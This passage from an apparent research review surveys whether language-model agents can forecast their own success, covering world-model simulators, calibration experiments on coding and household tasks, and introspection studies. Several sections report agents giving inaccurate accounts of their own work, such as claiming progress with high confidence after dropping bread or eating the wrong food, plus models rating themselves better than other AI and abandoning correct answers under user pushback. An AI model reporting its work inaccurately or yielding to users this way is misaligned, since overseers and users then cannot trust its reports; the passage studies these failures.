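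Agents that called the simulator more often succeeded less often, but difficult tasks probably prompt more calls, so this doesn't show that the extra calls did harm. As the paper describes the procedure, each simulation also uses up one of a limited number of turns, which leaves fewer for acting and may explain some of the losses.

A perfect simulator could in principle give an agent a very good forecast of its own success. If chance plays no part, the agent can run the whole attempt in it and see whether it works. The researchers did not ask for forecasts, but agents that seldom call the simulator or misread its results would gain little from it when forecasting either.

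### Uncertainty about the present

A simulation can also hide what an agent doesn't know about its current situation. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driver who wants to change lanes but can't see into the blind spot. A simulation may start with the blind spot empty and show a safe lane change. If there is a 5% chance of a car being there, ten independent simulations will all show an empty blind spot about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). It would be more useful to know that the blind spot is uncertain, because the driver could then look before deciding.

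Kumar and colleagues therefore let agents ask about the present as well as the future. In ALFWorld, an agent could ask where an object might be and get a list of possible places with probabilities. It could also have a program check whether an action was possible. Across three text games and three language models, agents with both tools did better than those with neither, and generally better than those with only one. The possibility check made little difference to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the game where it had the most room to improve, probably because it seldom tried impossible actions. Qwen and Gemma had gained little from predicting failures for a similar reason.

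Part of the benefit came from new information. The researchers had built the list of places by hand, using the game's rules for where objects can start. In one game, Sonnet had to heat an egg and put it in the bin. Without the list, it ran out of steps while searching cupboards and drawers where the game never puts eggs. With the list, it eventually looked in the bin, where the egg was. A tool that only remembered past observations helped less than the full list, but it also lacked the game's rules, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of knowing the rules from the benefit of stating uncertainty.

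In a further test, the researchers changed the game so that the object was much more likely to be in some places than others, and told one group of agents the possible places but not their probabilities. These agents eventually solved about as many games as agents that also knew the probabilities, but they took longer. An agent could also use the probabilities to forecast its own success. If it has time to search only three places, and the chances of the object being there are 40%, 20% and 10%, it will find the object 70% of the time. If it imagined the object only in the most likely place, it would instead predict certain success.

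### When other people act too

In a household game nothing changes unless the agent acts, but in most markets, negotiations and competitions the outcome also depends on what other people do. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, studied two such settings, the board game Diplomacy and the betting market Polymarket, using records of human behaviour.

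In the board game Diplomacy, seven players write orders for their armies and fleets in secret. The orders take effect at the same time, and fixed rules decide the result. Researchers trained the language model Qwen3-8B on 20,000 examples from game records to predict the next board position. It predicted the whole board correctly 65.1% of the time when given every player's orders. Accuracy fell to 20.8% when it was given only one player's orders, which is all a player knows when planning a move.

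A single misplaced unit makes a whole board count as wrong, so the researchers also used a score that matches units one by one. On that score the model reached 97.7 out of 100 when given all players' orders and 84.3 when given only one player's. The second figure is only slightly above the 81.5 that comes from copying the old board unchanged.

More training taught the model the rules of the game but not what the other players would do. With 320,000 examples, its accuracy at predicting whole boards rose to 93.8% when it was given every player's orders, but only to 24.4% when it was given one player's. Some of the remaining error may be unavoidable, because players choose in secret. The researchers also used DipNet, a program trained to imitate human players, to predict the other players' orders, then applied the exact rules to those predictions. This method got 24.7% of boards right.

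The errors grew when the model built on its own predictions. A fleet misplaced in the first step changes what every nearby player can do in the second. Over five steps, when the model was given every player's orders, its unit-by-unit score was 94.1 if it continued from its own predicted boards and 97.9 if it received the true board at each step. When it was given only one player's orders, the scores were 55.4 and 86.5.

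On Polymarket, traders bet on real events, and the model had to predict whether a price would fall, rise or stay the same over the next hour. Qwen3-8B was right 65.5% of the time when given all the traders' orders and 60.2% when given only one trader's. The gap is smaller than in Diplomacy, partly because many of the examples began with a large order that could move the price by itself. Giving a smaller model the other traders' orders raised its accuracy by only about one point in those cases, but by about 22 points when the trader it was following did nothing.

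The researchers also had Qwen3-8B predict the price a day ahead in two ways, either hour by hour or directly. Given one trader's orders, it got the direction right 57.0% of the time hour by hour and 59.0% directly, although the hourly version also received updates on trading activity. Neither method had a smaller average price error than assuming the price would not change. A step-by-step simulation can therefore be less accurate than a simpler estimate, even with more information.

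### Plans that succeed only in imagination

Ni and colleagues also ran the most direct test of whether an agent's simulated success matches its real success. An agent controlled by DipNet played from 500 Diplomacy positions and succeeded if it had at least as many supply centres after ten phases as at the start. It played once in the real game and once in each language model's simulation of the game. The researchers then replayed its orders from each simulation in the real game, where the opponents responded to the real board. The agent succeeded 65.0% of the time when it played directly in the real game.

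| Simulator and the orders it received | Success inside the model | Same orders replayed in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, agent's orders only | 82.8% | 42.2% |
| GPT-6-Sol, agent's orders only | 83.6% | 39.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, all players' orders | 55.6% | 50.6% |
| GPT-6-Sol, all players' orders | 41.0% | 41.4% |

Qwen3-8B's forecast of 82.8% is about 18 points too high if the agent responds to the real board as it plays. If it instead follows its imagined orders whatever happens, the forecast is about 41 points too high, because orders that suited the imagined board often don't suit the real one.

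One likely cause of the overconfidence is that the simulated opponents are too harmless. In the phases where players' moves interact most, none of the language models predicted the board better than a rule that carries out the agent's own orders and assumes everyone else does nothing, and so captures no supply centres. When the models received every player's orders, the bias reversed, and simulated success was lower than the 65.0% the agent achieved in the real game.

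Comparing plans inside such a model is also difficult. The researchers changed the agent's orders in ways that made no difference to the next board, given the other players' real orders. Qwen3-8B predicted a difference in 59.6% of these cases when it had to imagine the other players' orders, and in 29.4% when it was given them. If a model imagines quiet neighbours for one plan and aggressive neighbours for another, the first plan will look better for reasons unrelated to its quality.

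Such errors expose an agent to the optimizer's curse. The researchers let an agent choose among up to 32 sets of orders, using a smaller Qwen3 model trained on 320,000 examples. As the number of options grew, the chosen plan's predicted gain in supply centres rose, but its real gain did not. When the same model was given the other players' orders, more options did improve results, and with ten options the agent did nearly as well as one that compared them using the real rules.

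Games played inside the model were nevertheless useful for training. A policy trained on 1,000 successful real games succeeded in 47.5% of 200 test games. Adding 1,000 games that had succeeded only inside the model raised this to 53.5%, close to the 54.0% reached by training on 2,000 real games. Yet the same model overestimated the original agent's success rate by almost 10 points. The agent succeeded 72.5% of the time in the model and 62.9% of the time from the same positions in the real game. This error was not apparent from the trained policy's improvement.

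## Language-model agents asked for their chance of success

Researchers can also ask a language model for its probability of success, let it try, and score that probability against the result. Whether the model could have simulated the attempt depends on what it could see and write before it replied. In several experiments, it could reply with only a percentage.

### From answering a question to finishing a task

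In early work on questions rather than tasks, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained language models to predict whether they would answer a trivia question correctly (*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*). For each training question, the model first wrote 30 answers. If 20 were right, the model learned to forecast about 67%. The researchers read the forecast from an extra output at the last word of the question, before the model had written anything, so it could not simulate an attempt in text.

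On new trivia questions, the largest model's forecasts were well calibrated and separated the questions it usually got right from the others with an AUROC of 0.86. The forecasts generalized only partly to other kinds of problems. Without further training, AUROC was 0.93 for arithmetic, 0.69 for writing short programs and 0.61 for guessing the last word of a passage. On the word-guessing task, the forecasts were far too low throughout, and their Brier score of 0.43 was much worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%.

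The forecasts responded to new information. For a question about which state had founded a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, the forecast rose from 18% to 78% when the researchers gave the model an encyclopedia article containing the answer. The model may still have learned mainly which questions are hard for any model. Tests of self-knowledge examine this possibility more closely.

An agent carrying out a task can fail in more ways than a model naming the capital of France. An agent that knows how to fix a bug may still edit the wrong file, misread an error message or run out of steps. Kaddour and colleagues therefore replaced the "probability that I know" with the "probability that I succeed", which has to cover the whole sequence of actions.

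### Forecasting a program before writing it

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, first tested single-step tasks. They showed models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families 1,140 short programming tasks and asked them to estimate their chance of solving each in a single attempt. They warned the models in the prompt that wrongly predicting success could lead to a very costly mistake. Separately, the models attempted the tasks.

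Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by likelihood of success. Among the Claude models, the more capable ones were less overconfident and tended to rank tasks better. The Llama and GPT models showed no such trend, and several ranked tasks better than most Claude models did.

The researchers sensibly switched off hidden reasoning, the text that some models write for themselves before replying. A climber can imagine a whole route without leaving the ground, but a model that imagines every line of a program has already written it, so its forecast would be a judgement of finished work. The experiment therefore measures how well models judge a task from cues, such as how familiar it looks. It does not show that a forecast based on simulation would be overconfident.

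### Sensible choices that earned nothing

In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered a model nine programming tasks, one after another. If it accepted a task, it earned $1 for a correct program and lost $1 for an incorrect one. Before each decision, it stated its chance of success. It could see its earlier offers, programs and results, and was instructed to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

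The researchers drew the tasks from 271 that all the models originally tested had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. Each of the 512 possible sequences of solvable and unsolvable tasks across nine offers was used once, so every offer had a 50% chance of being solvable. Accepting every offer or declining every offer would earn nothing on average, while a perfect forecaster would earn $4.50 on average over the nine offers.

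Each model had a fairly consistent cut-off, accepting work when its stated chance of success was higher and declining when it was lower, although the cut-off could shift with the model's earnings. An agent that cares only about average profit should accept any work with a chance above 50%, but the models were more cautious. If an agent gives a lost dollar three times the weight of a gained one, for example, its cut-off should be 75%, because 0.75 × 1 = 0.25 × 3.

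Such choices can be sensible and still earn nothing if the forecasts are too high. Suppose an agent with a cut-off of 70% forecasts 85% for five tasks it can do and 75% for five it can't. It ranks the tasks perfectly, but it accepts all ten and makes no money. If all its forecasts fall by 10 points, it accepts only the five tasks it can do and earns $5. Its ranking is the same, and its average forecast of 70% is still 20 points too high.

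By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the work, and its profits had risen. Its forecasts had fallen much less than its acceptance rate, and it ranked tasks no better than before. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to earn considerably more. GPT-4.1 failed about as often as Sonnet 3.5, but its forecasts and decisions barely changed, and its profit stayed near zero. No model's average forecast fell to 50%, even though each model was shown its own record.

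The match between forecasts and decisions is weaker evidence than it looks, because each model gave both in one short reply, with the percentage first, and the decision may have followed from that number. A model not asked for a percentage might decide differently. The researchers had again switched off hidden reasoning, so these forecasts also came from cues, plus a short record of past results.

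Declining more tasks helps only if the agent declines the ones it can't complete. Chen and colleagues used an automated search to change the instructions and control program around GPT-5.5 so that it would stop when a task was impossible. On new customer-service tasks, the version selected only for stopping completed 9 of the 32 tasks that were possible, compared with 19 for the original version, and handled impossible tasks no better. A version selected for both stopping and finishing also completed 19. Each figure comes from one run per task.

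### Forecasts that change during the work

During longer tasks, a model can revise its forecast as it works. In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 software repairs, with up to 70 commands for each. After every command, they asked the model for its chance of success. Four models used hidden reasoning, which gave them room to simulate the rest of the repair, although the researchers did not tell them to. These four forecast no better than the others, and sometimes worse. Even the first forecast was not quite made in advance, because it came after one command.

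Most forecasts did not improve as the models learned about the code, although the researchers had expected them to. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence first rose quickly on repairs that would succeed, which improved their ranking of the repairs. It then rose slowly on repairs that would fail, and the ranking became worse than at the start. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident, and only four of the ten models ranked their repairs significantly better after finishing than after the first command.

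In their bug-fixing experiment, Kaddour and colleagues also asked for forecasts during and after the attempts. The forecasts always came from a different agent than the one doing the repair. The table gives the average forecast at each stage, as a percentage.

| When the agent forecast | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attempt | 70 | 99 | 64 |
| A quarter of the way through | 67 | 87 | 58 |
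| Halfway | 63 | 80 | 37 |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47 | 67 | 17 |
| Afterwards, reviewing the repair | 73 | 77 | 61 |
| Afterwards, told to look for bugs | 61 | 62 | 47 |
| Actual success rate | 35 | 22 | 27 |

The forecasting agent could not try out a repair before the attempt, but it could have imagined one, and the reasons it gave sometimes mentioned a particular step. In a task about a web browser's dark mode, one agent forecast a 45% chance of success because the repair needed the exact name of a setting, which it could not look up. The agent that later reviewed the finished repair found the logic sound and estimated 82%, but the repair failed.

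This fits the overall pattern, in which forecasts made beforehand ranked the tasks slightly better than reviews made afterwards. AUROC was 0.62 before and 0.58 after for GPT, 0.64 and 0.55 for Claude, and 0.53 and 0.51 for Gemini. But with 100 tasks the uncertainty is large. Claude's range is 0.49 to 0.78 for forecasts and 0.42 to 0.67 for reviews, so there may be no real difference. Still, it is surprising that seeing the repair gave no measurable advantage. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair draws attention away from how hard the task is.

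Midway through the work, confidence fell in 71% of GPT's attempts and 97% of Claude's, but it fell about as much in attempts that went on to succeed as in those that failed. Claude's drop was slightly larger in the successful attempts, at 46 points compared with 38. Its average forecast went from far too high to too low, so it must have been about right at some point in between, even though the forecasts didn't distinguish repairs that would work from those that wouldn't. Gemini was a partial exception, because its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 between the first and second checks.

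Claude models grew more confident in one experiment and less confident in the other. One possible reason is that Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work for its chance of success, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a second agent to judge unfinished work and consider whether it showed signs of confusion. The tasks and Claude versions also differed, so the two experiments cannot show whether this reason is correct.

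### Asking for bugs instead of approval

Telling the reviewing agent that its job was to find problems lowered the average forecast by 12 to 15 points. The forecasts became more accurate for all three models, but lowering forecasts is bound to make them more accurate when most repairs fail and the forecasts start out too high. A more useful test is whether the agents lowered their forecasts more for bad repairs than for good ones.

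The bug-finding prompt lowered GPT's forecasts almost equally for repairs that worked (by 11 points) and repairs that didn't (by 12), and AUROC fell from 0.58 to 0.55. Rescaling the forecasts from GPT's ordinary reviews to match its past success rate would have lowered its calibration error much further, to 0.01 compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. But those forecasts hardly distinguished good repairs from bad ones, so after rescaling they would presumably all be close to 35%.

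The other two models' forecasts seem to have become somewhat more informative. Claude's forecasts fell by 8 points for working repairs and 16 for failed ones, and Gemini's by 5 and 18. AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64 for Claude and from 0.51 to 0.57 for Gemini. Neither model's difference between working and failed repairs was statistically significant. The more thorough reviews cost about twice as much.

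Looking for bugs helped in one case, where a repair to a library catalogue added a new identifier to a list of fields to fetch. The ordinary reviewer noted that this matched how the program handled similar identifiers and gave the repair an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs followed the identifier further through the program and found that a later function would leave it out of the result. It gave the repair a 25% chance, and the repair failed. This reviewer worked out what the program would do without running it, which is a kind of simulation, but of the program rather than of the agent's own future work.

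The bug-finding prompt also made the models disagree more. Before the attempts, all three models gave the same verdict (above or below 50%) on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared verdicts were correct. When they looked for bugs after the attempts, they agreed on 44% of the tasks, and 38% of those shared verdicts were correct. Agreement is weak evidence of accuracy when forecasters share an error, as with several world models trained on the same recordings.

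### Small and large models at the command line

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested newer models on tasks that an agent completes by typing commands, such as configuring a system or repairing code. The models included GLM-5.2, a large model whose weights anyone can download, and Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, which are small enough to run on a personal device. Each model attempted every task 32 times. One attempt shows only whether the model succeeded that time, but 32 are enough to estimate its chance of success on the task with a standard error of at most 9 percentage points.

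All three models were overconfident on both sets of tasks. The forecasts in the table are the actual success rates plus the reported gaps.

| | Easier set: forecast | Easier set: actual | Harder set: forecast | Harder set: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 86% | 73% | 77% | 62% |
| Tmax-9B | 77% | 55% | 56% | 32% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 42% | 63% | 22% |

The models lowered their forecasts for the harder tasks, but not by enough, so their overconfidence grew by two or three points. People also become more overconfident when quizzes get harder.

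GLM-5.2 had the best Brier score on the easier set, at 0.21, compared with 0.30 for Tmax-9B and 0.40 for Qwen3.5-9B. Part of its advantage comes from succeeding more often, which makes a high forecast more likely to be right. If each model had always forecast its own success rate, the scores would have been about 0.20, 0.25 and 0.24 respectively, so none of them did better than a constant forecast.

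Two tasks highlighted in the paper show that a forecast can be accurate for one model and not for another. On one, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of its 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. On the other, Qwen3.5-9B forecast 18% and succeeded once, while GLM-5.2 forecast 96% and succeeded 29 times. The smaller model could evidently identify some of the tasks it was likely to fail.

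These forecasts had little to do with simulation. The models saw only the task description, had no access to the computer they would be using, and had to reply with just a number. They also had no information about the harness, the program that passes their commands to the computer and returns the results. Qwen3.5-9B completed 43% of the easier tasks with one harness and 25% with another, so the same forecast would have been about 18 points more overconfident with the second.

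### Household tasks that go wrong

*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave models much more opportunity to simulate. It tested eight recent models, including GPT-6.1 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 100 tasks in simulated homes and other rooms. Some tasks needed only a single gesture, while others had several parts, such as washing one's face and then eating bread. The models used a high level of reasoning, with up to 16,384 tokens per reply, and saw the room and a list of possible actions before making their first forecast. They could have imagined the whole attempt, but the instructions did not require it, so the results cannot show how often they did.

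The researchers also made things go wrong in about half the attempts. A door might fail to open, or an object might slip from the agent's hand, and the agent had to notice this from what it saw next.

Before starting, the models generally expected to complete almost everything. Some of this overestimate may be due to the mishaps, which would have been hard to predict. As they worked, the models lowered their forecasts towards the actual result. All eight were more accurate at the end than at the beginning, but they still tended to overestimate what they had completed.

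The models also got worse at judging their current progress over the same period. Late in the attempts, they overestimated how much they had already done by 11 to 22 percentage points. They often missed setbacks. In one case, the agent dropped its bread and then reported progress with 88% confidence, because it took its empty hand as a sign that it had finished eating, even though the bread was in plain view on the floor. In another case, an agent told to eat bread picked up and ate an aubergine, then reported progress with 96% confidence.

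Such mistakes also affect the forecasts. When an agent wrongly reported progress and changed its forecast at the same time, the share of the task it expected to complete rose by 31 points on average, and the accuracy of its forecasts fell by 27 points. This is a problem for any agent that simulates again from its current situation. A robot that observes its surroundings after each action can correct earlier drift only if it recognises what it sees.

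In this experiment, each model forecast which requirements it would meet, then gave the probability that this forecast was exactly right, rather than its chance of completing the task. If an agent says with 90% confidence that it will wash its face but not find the bread, and this is what happens, its forecast is correct even though it failed the task. AUROC for the first forecasts ranged from 0.72 to 0.87. Because it measures how well the models distinguished their correct forecasts from their incorrect ones, it is not comparable with the bug-fixing agent's 0.62.

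Yang and colleagues also tested a simple correction, which leaves the forecasts alone and changes only the confidence attached to them. It converts a confidence q into log-odds, ln(q / (1 − q)), and then applies

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b,

with a and b chosen to fit each model's record. With a = 0.5 and b = −1, for example, a confidence of 99% becomes 79%, 90% becomes 52% and 70% becomes 36%. The researchers fitted a and b on some of the tasks and tested the result on others. The table shows the calibration error in percentage points.

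| | First forecast | First forecast, corrected | Judgement at the end | Judgement at the end, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 35 | 8 | 27 | 9 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 14 | 8 | 14 | 11 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 34 | 8 | 19 | 12 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 26 | 13 | 9 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 34 | 9 | 13 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 49 | 7 | 33 | 10 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 55 | 13 | 35 | 14 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 40 | 10 | 22 | 13 |

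Much of the remaining error may be due to chance. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who made 100 forecasts, spread evenly over five confidence levels from 10% to 90%, would still typically show a calibration error of about 7 points.

The correction cannot help a model tell its right answers from its wrong ones, because it keeps them in the same order of confidence or, if a is 0, gives them all the same confidence. The second case nearly happened when Gemini judged whether its latest action had made progress. Its AUROC was only 0.53, and its confidence hardly varied after correction, but its calibration error fell from 20 points to 0.03. The method also needs a record of similar tasks with known results, so it adds an outside view to the model's own forecast.

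### The same questions for people

People are also overconfident about many tasks, so a fair comparison must give people and models the same tasks. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) did this with three games in which players predicted their own scores. In the first, players guessed what 20 rough sketches showed. The second had 22 trivia questions that were hard to look up, such as whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players had hit exactly one home run in a season. The third had 30 questions about an unnamed university, based mostly on unpublished data.

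Everyone first played a short practice round and learned the right answers. They then predicted their score in the main round, played it without feedback, and estimated their score afterwards. Between 110 and 164 people played each game, and the researchers ran each chatbot through it 30 or 100 times. The table shows the average overestimate, in number of correct answers, before and after the main round. A minus sign means an underestimate.

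| | Sketches (20) | Trivia (22) | University (30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | +0.7, then +0.5 | −0.4, then −1.8 | +2.5, then +1.3 |
| ChatGPT | +0.7, then +3.6 | +3.3, then +3.4 | +6.4, then +6.6 |
| Gemini | +9.1, then +13.5 | +4.9, then +6.7 | +1.1, then +3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet | not tested | −2.1, then −1.1 | −0.3, then +1.0 |
| Claude Haiku | not tested | +1.6, then +0.5 | +3.9, then +3.4 |

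In six of the ten comparisons between a chatbot and people, the chatbot's forecast was closer on average to its actual score than people's forecasts were to theirs. In three, it was further away. Claude Sonnet predicted a lower score than it went on to get both times.

These averages make the chatbots look somewhat better than they are. People's forecasts for the trivia game were almost right as a group, but the typical person was off by 3.5 questions because some guessed far too high and others far too low. Repeated conversations with one chatbot produce similar forecasts, so they resemble asking one person many times. A chatbot with a small bias will therefore forecast more accurately than most individuals, even if people as a group have a smaller bias.

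People and chatbots differed more in what they learned from playing. People's estimates never became significantly less accurate after the main round, and they improved for the sketches. Gemini's estimates got worse in all three games. It predicted that it would recognise 10 of 20 sketches, recognised about one, and afterwards estimated that it had recognised 14. Claude Haiku's estimates improved both times, so not all language models fail to learn from the game. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) found a related effect with exam questions, where models were less overconfident when researchers first asked only for their confidence and then asked separately for the answer.

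As in the dot experiment, neither group had seen the questions before making their predictions, so they had to rely on the practice round and on general beliefs about their abilities. The games therefore compare how well people and chatbots judge their own average performance. They do not show how people would compare with agents at forecasting success on a long task that both could study first. Barkan and colleagues note that giving people the agents' long programming tasks would cost far more than giving them a quiz, so their experiments leave open whether a programmer who read the same bug reports would have forecast any better.

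## Tests of whether language models know themselves

An accurate forecast does not show how an agent arrived at it. A language model that correctly expects to fail a task may have simulated its own attempt, may have learned in training that it is bad at, say, long multiplication, or may know only that the task is hard for any model. A forecast based only on general difficulty will be wrong whenever this model's abilities differ from those of other models.

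Researchers try to separate these possibilities by comparing the model with an outsider that has the same information. Suppose a friend has watched all of a climber's climbs. If the climber predicts her results better than her friend does, she is probably using something only she can feel, such as the strain in her forearms. Philosophers call this privileged access. If she does no better, she may still have simulated the climb, because her friend could have made an equally good forecast another way.

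### Predicting one's own next word

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained language models to answer questions about what they would say. For example, a model might be given the words "Near the summits of Mount" and asked for the second letter of the word it would write next. If that word is "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so it couldn't write the word first and then read off the letter. The researchers checked each prediction by giving the model the same opening in a separate conversation.

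They then trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. The table shows how often each model's predictions were right on new kinds of prompt.

| Model whose behaviour was predicted | Predictions by Llama 70B | Predictions by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 36.6% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the result can't be due to one model being better at prediction. More examples would probably not have closed the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

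Stored facts about the model's past behaviour don't explain the results well either. The researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it further on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without including any new questions about itself. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. To predict the second letter of a word it would write, a model would first work out the word and then find the letter, all before producing any output. The researchers did not look for these steps inside the models, so this is a hypothesis. The models' advantage in predicting themselves also disappeared for some behaviour. When predicting whether Llama would be swayed by a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?", Llama was correct 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

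### A near-twin as the outsider

Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, so GPT-4o may predict Llama's behavior poorly even if Llama has no special access to itself. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, therefore compared models that were much more similar to each other. Their 21 models included some that differed only in the random values their training started from.

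One study used pairs of sentences that were almost the same, one grammatical and one not. It measured which sentence each model gave a higher probability, then asked the model which was better English. If a model has access to its own probabilities, its answers should match them better than they match the probabilities of a very similar model.

A model's answers agreed about as well with the probabilities of a nearly identical model as with its own. A second experiment, on choosing the next word, gave the same result, even for strings of random words, which had no correct answer for the models to agree on.

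However, the statistical test could miss even perfect self-access. Suppose a model's answers matched its own probabilities perfectly, and those probabilities had a correlation of 0.9 with its twin's. The answers would then have a correlation of 1 with the model's own probabilities and 0.9 with the twin's. The similarity between the models already predicts this difference, so the test would find no additional advantage for the model itself. The weak agreement between answers and probabilities is better evidence against self-access. In the grammar experiment, their correlation never exceeded 0.25, even within one model.

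The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Song and colleagues did not train their models to report on themselves, and Binder and colleagues' models also did poorly before such training, scoring about as well as if they had always given the most common answer. Training may therefore create an ability that models otherwise lack. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, trained models to report facts about their own processing, such as which of 256 sub-networks had been most active for a particular word. These facts can't be worked out from the text alone, so the models had gained access to information about their internal processing, though not about whether they would succeed at a task.

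### Answers that cues can explain

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined other evidence that models can observe their own internal states. In one experiment, a model read a false statement, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and then predicted which of three labels described how strongly it still favoured Paris. Researchers had calculated the correct label from the model's internal activity. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time, while a simple classifier given only two of the names, such as France and Rome, was right 50% of the time. Singh and colleagues suspect that the label depends on how common the names are, in which case the model could have predicted it without observing itself.

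In another kind of experiment, researchers alter a model's internal activity and test whether it can detect the change. Llama 3.1 70B often reported the change, but it also reported one when the researchers had only told it in the prompt to be obsessed with some topic. It may have been detecting that something was unusual, whatever the cause.

Singh and colleagues also argue that introspection in the strong sense requires a model to represent its own states as states, which simulating itself would not require. An agent that accurately simulated its next steps and reported the result would forecast well even if it did not represent itself as the one taking them.

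### Descriptions that fit any assistant

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models can predict their own behaviour across many situations. They used nine behavioural tests and twelve models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately. One test measured how often a model abandons a correct answer in each academic subject when the user objects. The model forecast its rate for every subject, and its score was the correlation between the forecasts and the measured rates.

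The researchers also asked each model the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". The table shows the average correlation between a model's answers and its real behaviour.

| What the model saw | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Seeing the items helped predict a model's behaviour, but asking the model about itself did not. The average of other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did (correlation 0.35), and other models' measured behaviour predicted it better still (0.53). Each model's answers fitted other models' behaviour (0.25) almost as well as its own (0.27).

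These results would mean little if the models all behaved alike, because there would be nothing individual to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the individual share of behaviour as

1 − (r / c)²,

where r is the correlation between a model's rates and the other models' average, and c is the highest correlation that the noise in the measurements allows. The share was about 0.97 in tests of whether agents break the policies they are supposed to follow, so there was plenty for a model to know about itself.

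The figure was only about 0.04 in the capability test, the closest of the nine to a forecast of success. Models mostly did poorly in the same subjects. When they were shown the items, their forecasts for themselves had a correlation of 0.43 with their own results, compared with 0.40 for their forecasts for AI agents in general. Other models' actual results had a correlation of 0.83, so they would have been a better guide to a model's weakest subjects than its own forecasts.

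Models predicted better results for themselves than for AI agents in general. On the six tests where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description put their own rate 0.15 lower on average. For example, a model might say that AI agents in general give in to the user 30% of the time but that it does so only 15% of the time. When models saw the exact items, the difference shrank to 0.09. On the capability test, where a high rate is good, models predicted a higher rate for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it is less reliable than their planned analyses. The difference may help explain why agents overestimate their chance of success, but those forecasts also depend on how well the agent understands the task.

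Giving a model a record of its past behaviour raised the correlation to 0.19. A different model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.28 from the same record, so the record was useful, but the model it described had no advantage in using it. Training a model on its own record improved some narrow predictions but also changed the behaviour it was supposed to predict, so its predictions partly described how it behaved before training.

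The largest models did not forecast themselves detectably better than smaller ones, although the uncertainty was wide enough to hide a modest improvement.

### Signals before the answer

A model's stated forecast may leave out information that its internal activity contains. Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, recorded this activity just after six models had read a question and before they wrote anything. They averaged the activity for trivia questions that a model went on to answer correctly (μ₁) and for those it got wrong (μ₀). The difference, w = μ₁ − μ₀, gives a direction from failure to success. For a new question with activity h, the score is

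(h − μ) · w / ‖w‖,

where μ is the midpoint between the two averages. A positive score means the activity is closer to the average for correct answers.

The researchers compared this score with the model's stated confidence and with an outside predictor trained on the text of the questions and the model's results. They trained both the score and the outside predictor only on trivia questions. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model.

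| Questions | Internal signal | Stated confidence | Outside predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Olympic medals | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Simple sums | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| School maths problems | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

On the first four kinds of question, the internal signal was better than stated confidence for all six models. The models evidently had information about their chances that their stated confidence did not reflect. The comparison somewhat favours the internal signal, because the researchers fitted it to thousands of known results, while the models had no practice at giving percentages. The signal also failed on the school maths problems, which take several steps to solve.

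A model may act on such a signal without stating it. *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, an interim research report, describes a game in which models could answer a question or pass it to a teammate. Most models tended to keep the questions they could answer and pass the others to the teammate. The correlation between their choices and their earlier results was at most 0.32, and part of it may come from surface cues such as question length.

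The internal signal might also reflect how hard a question is in general. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this by predicting one model's success from another model's internal activity. Across all the questions, a model's own activity was not consistently a better predictor than another model's. But agreement between the models could hide real self-knowledge. They were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions, so one model's results alone would correctly predict another's about 80% of the time.

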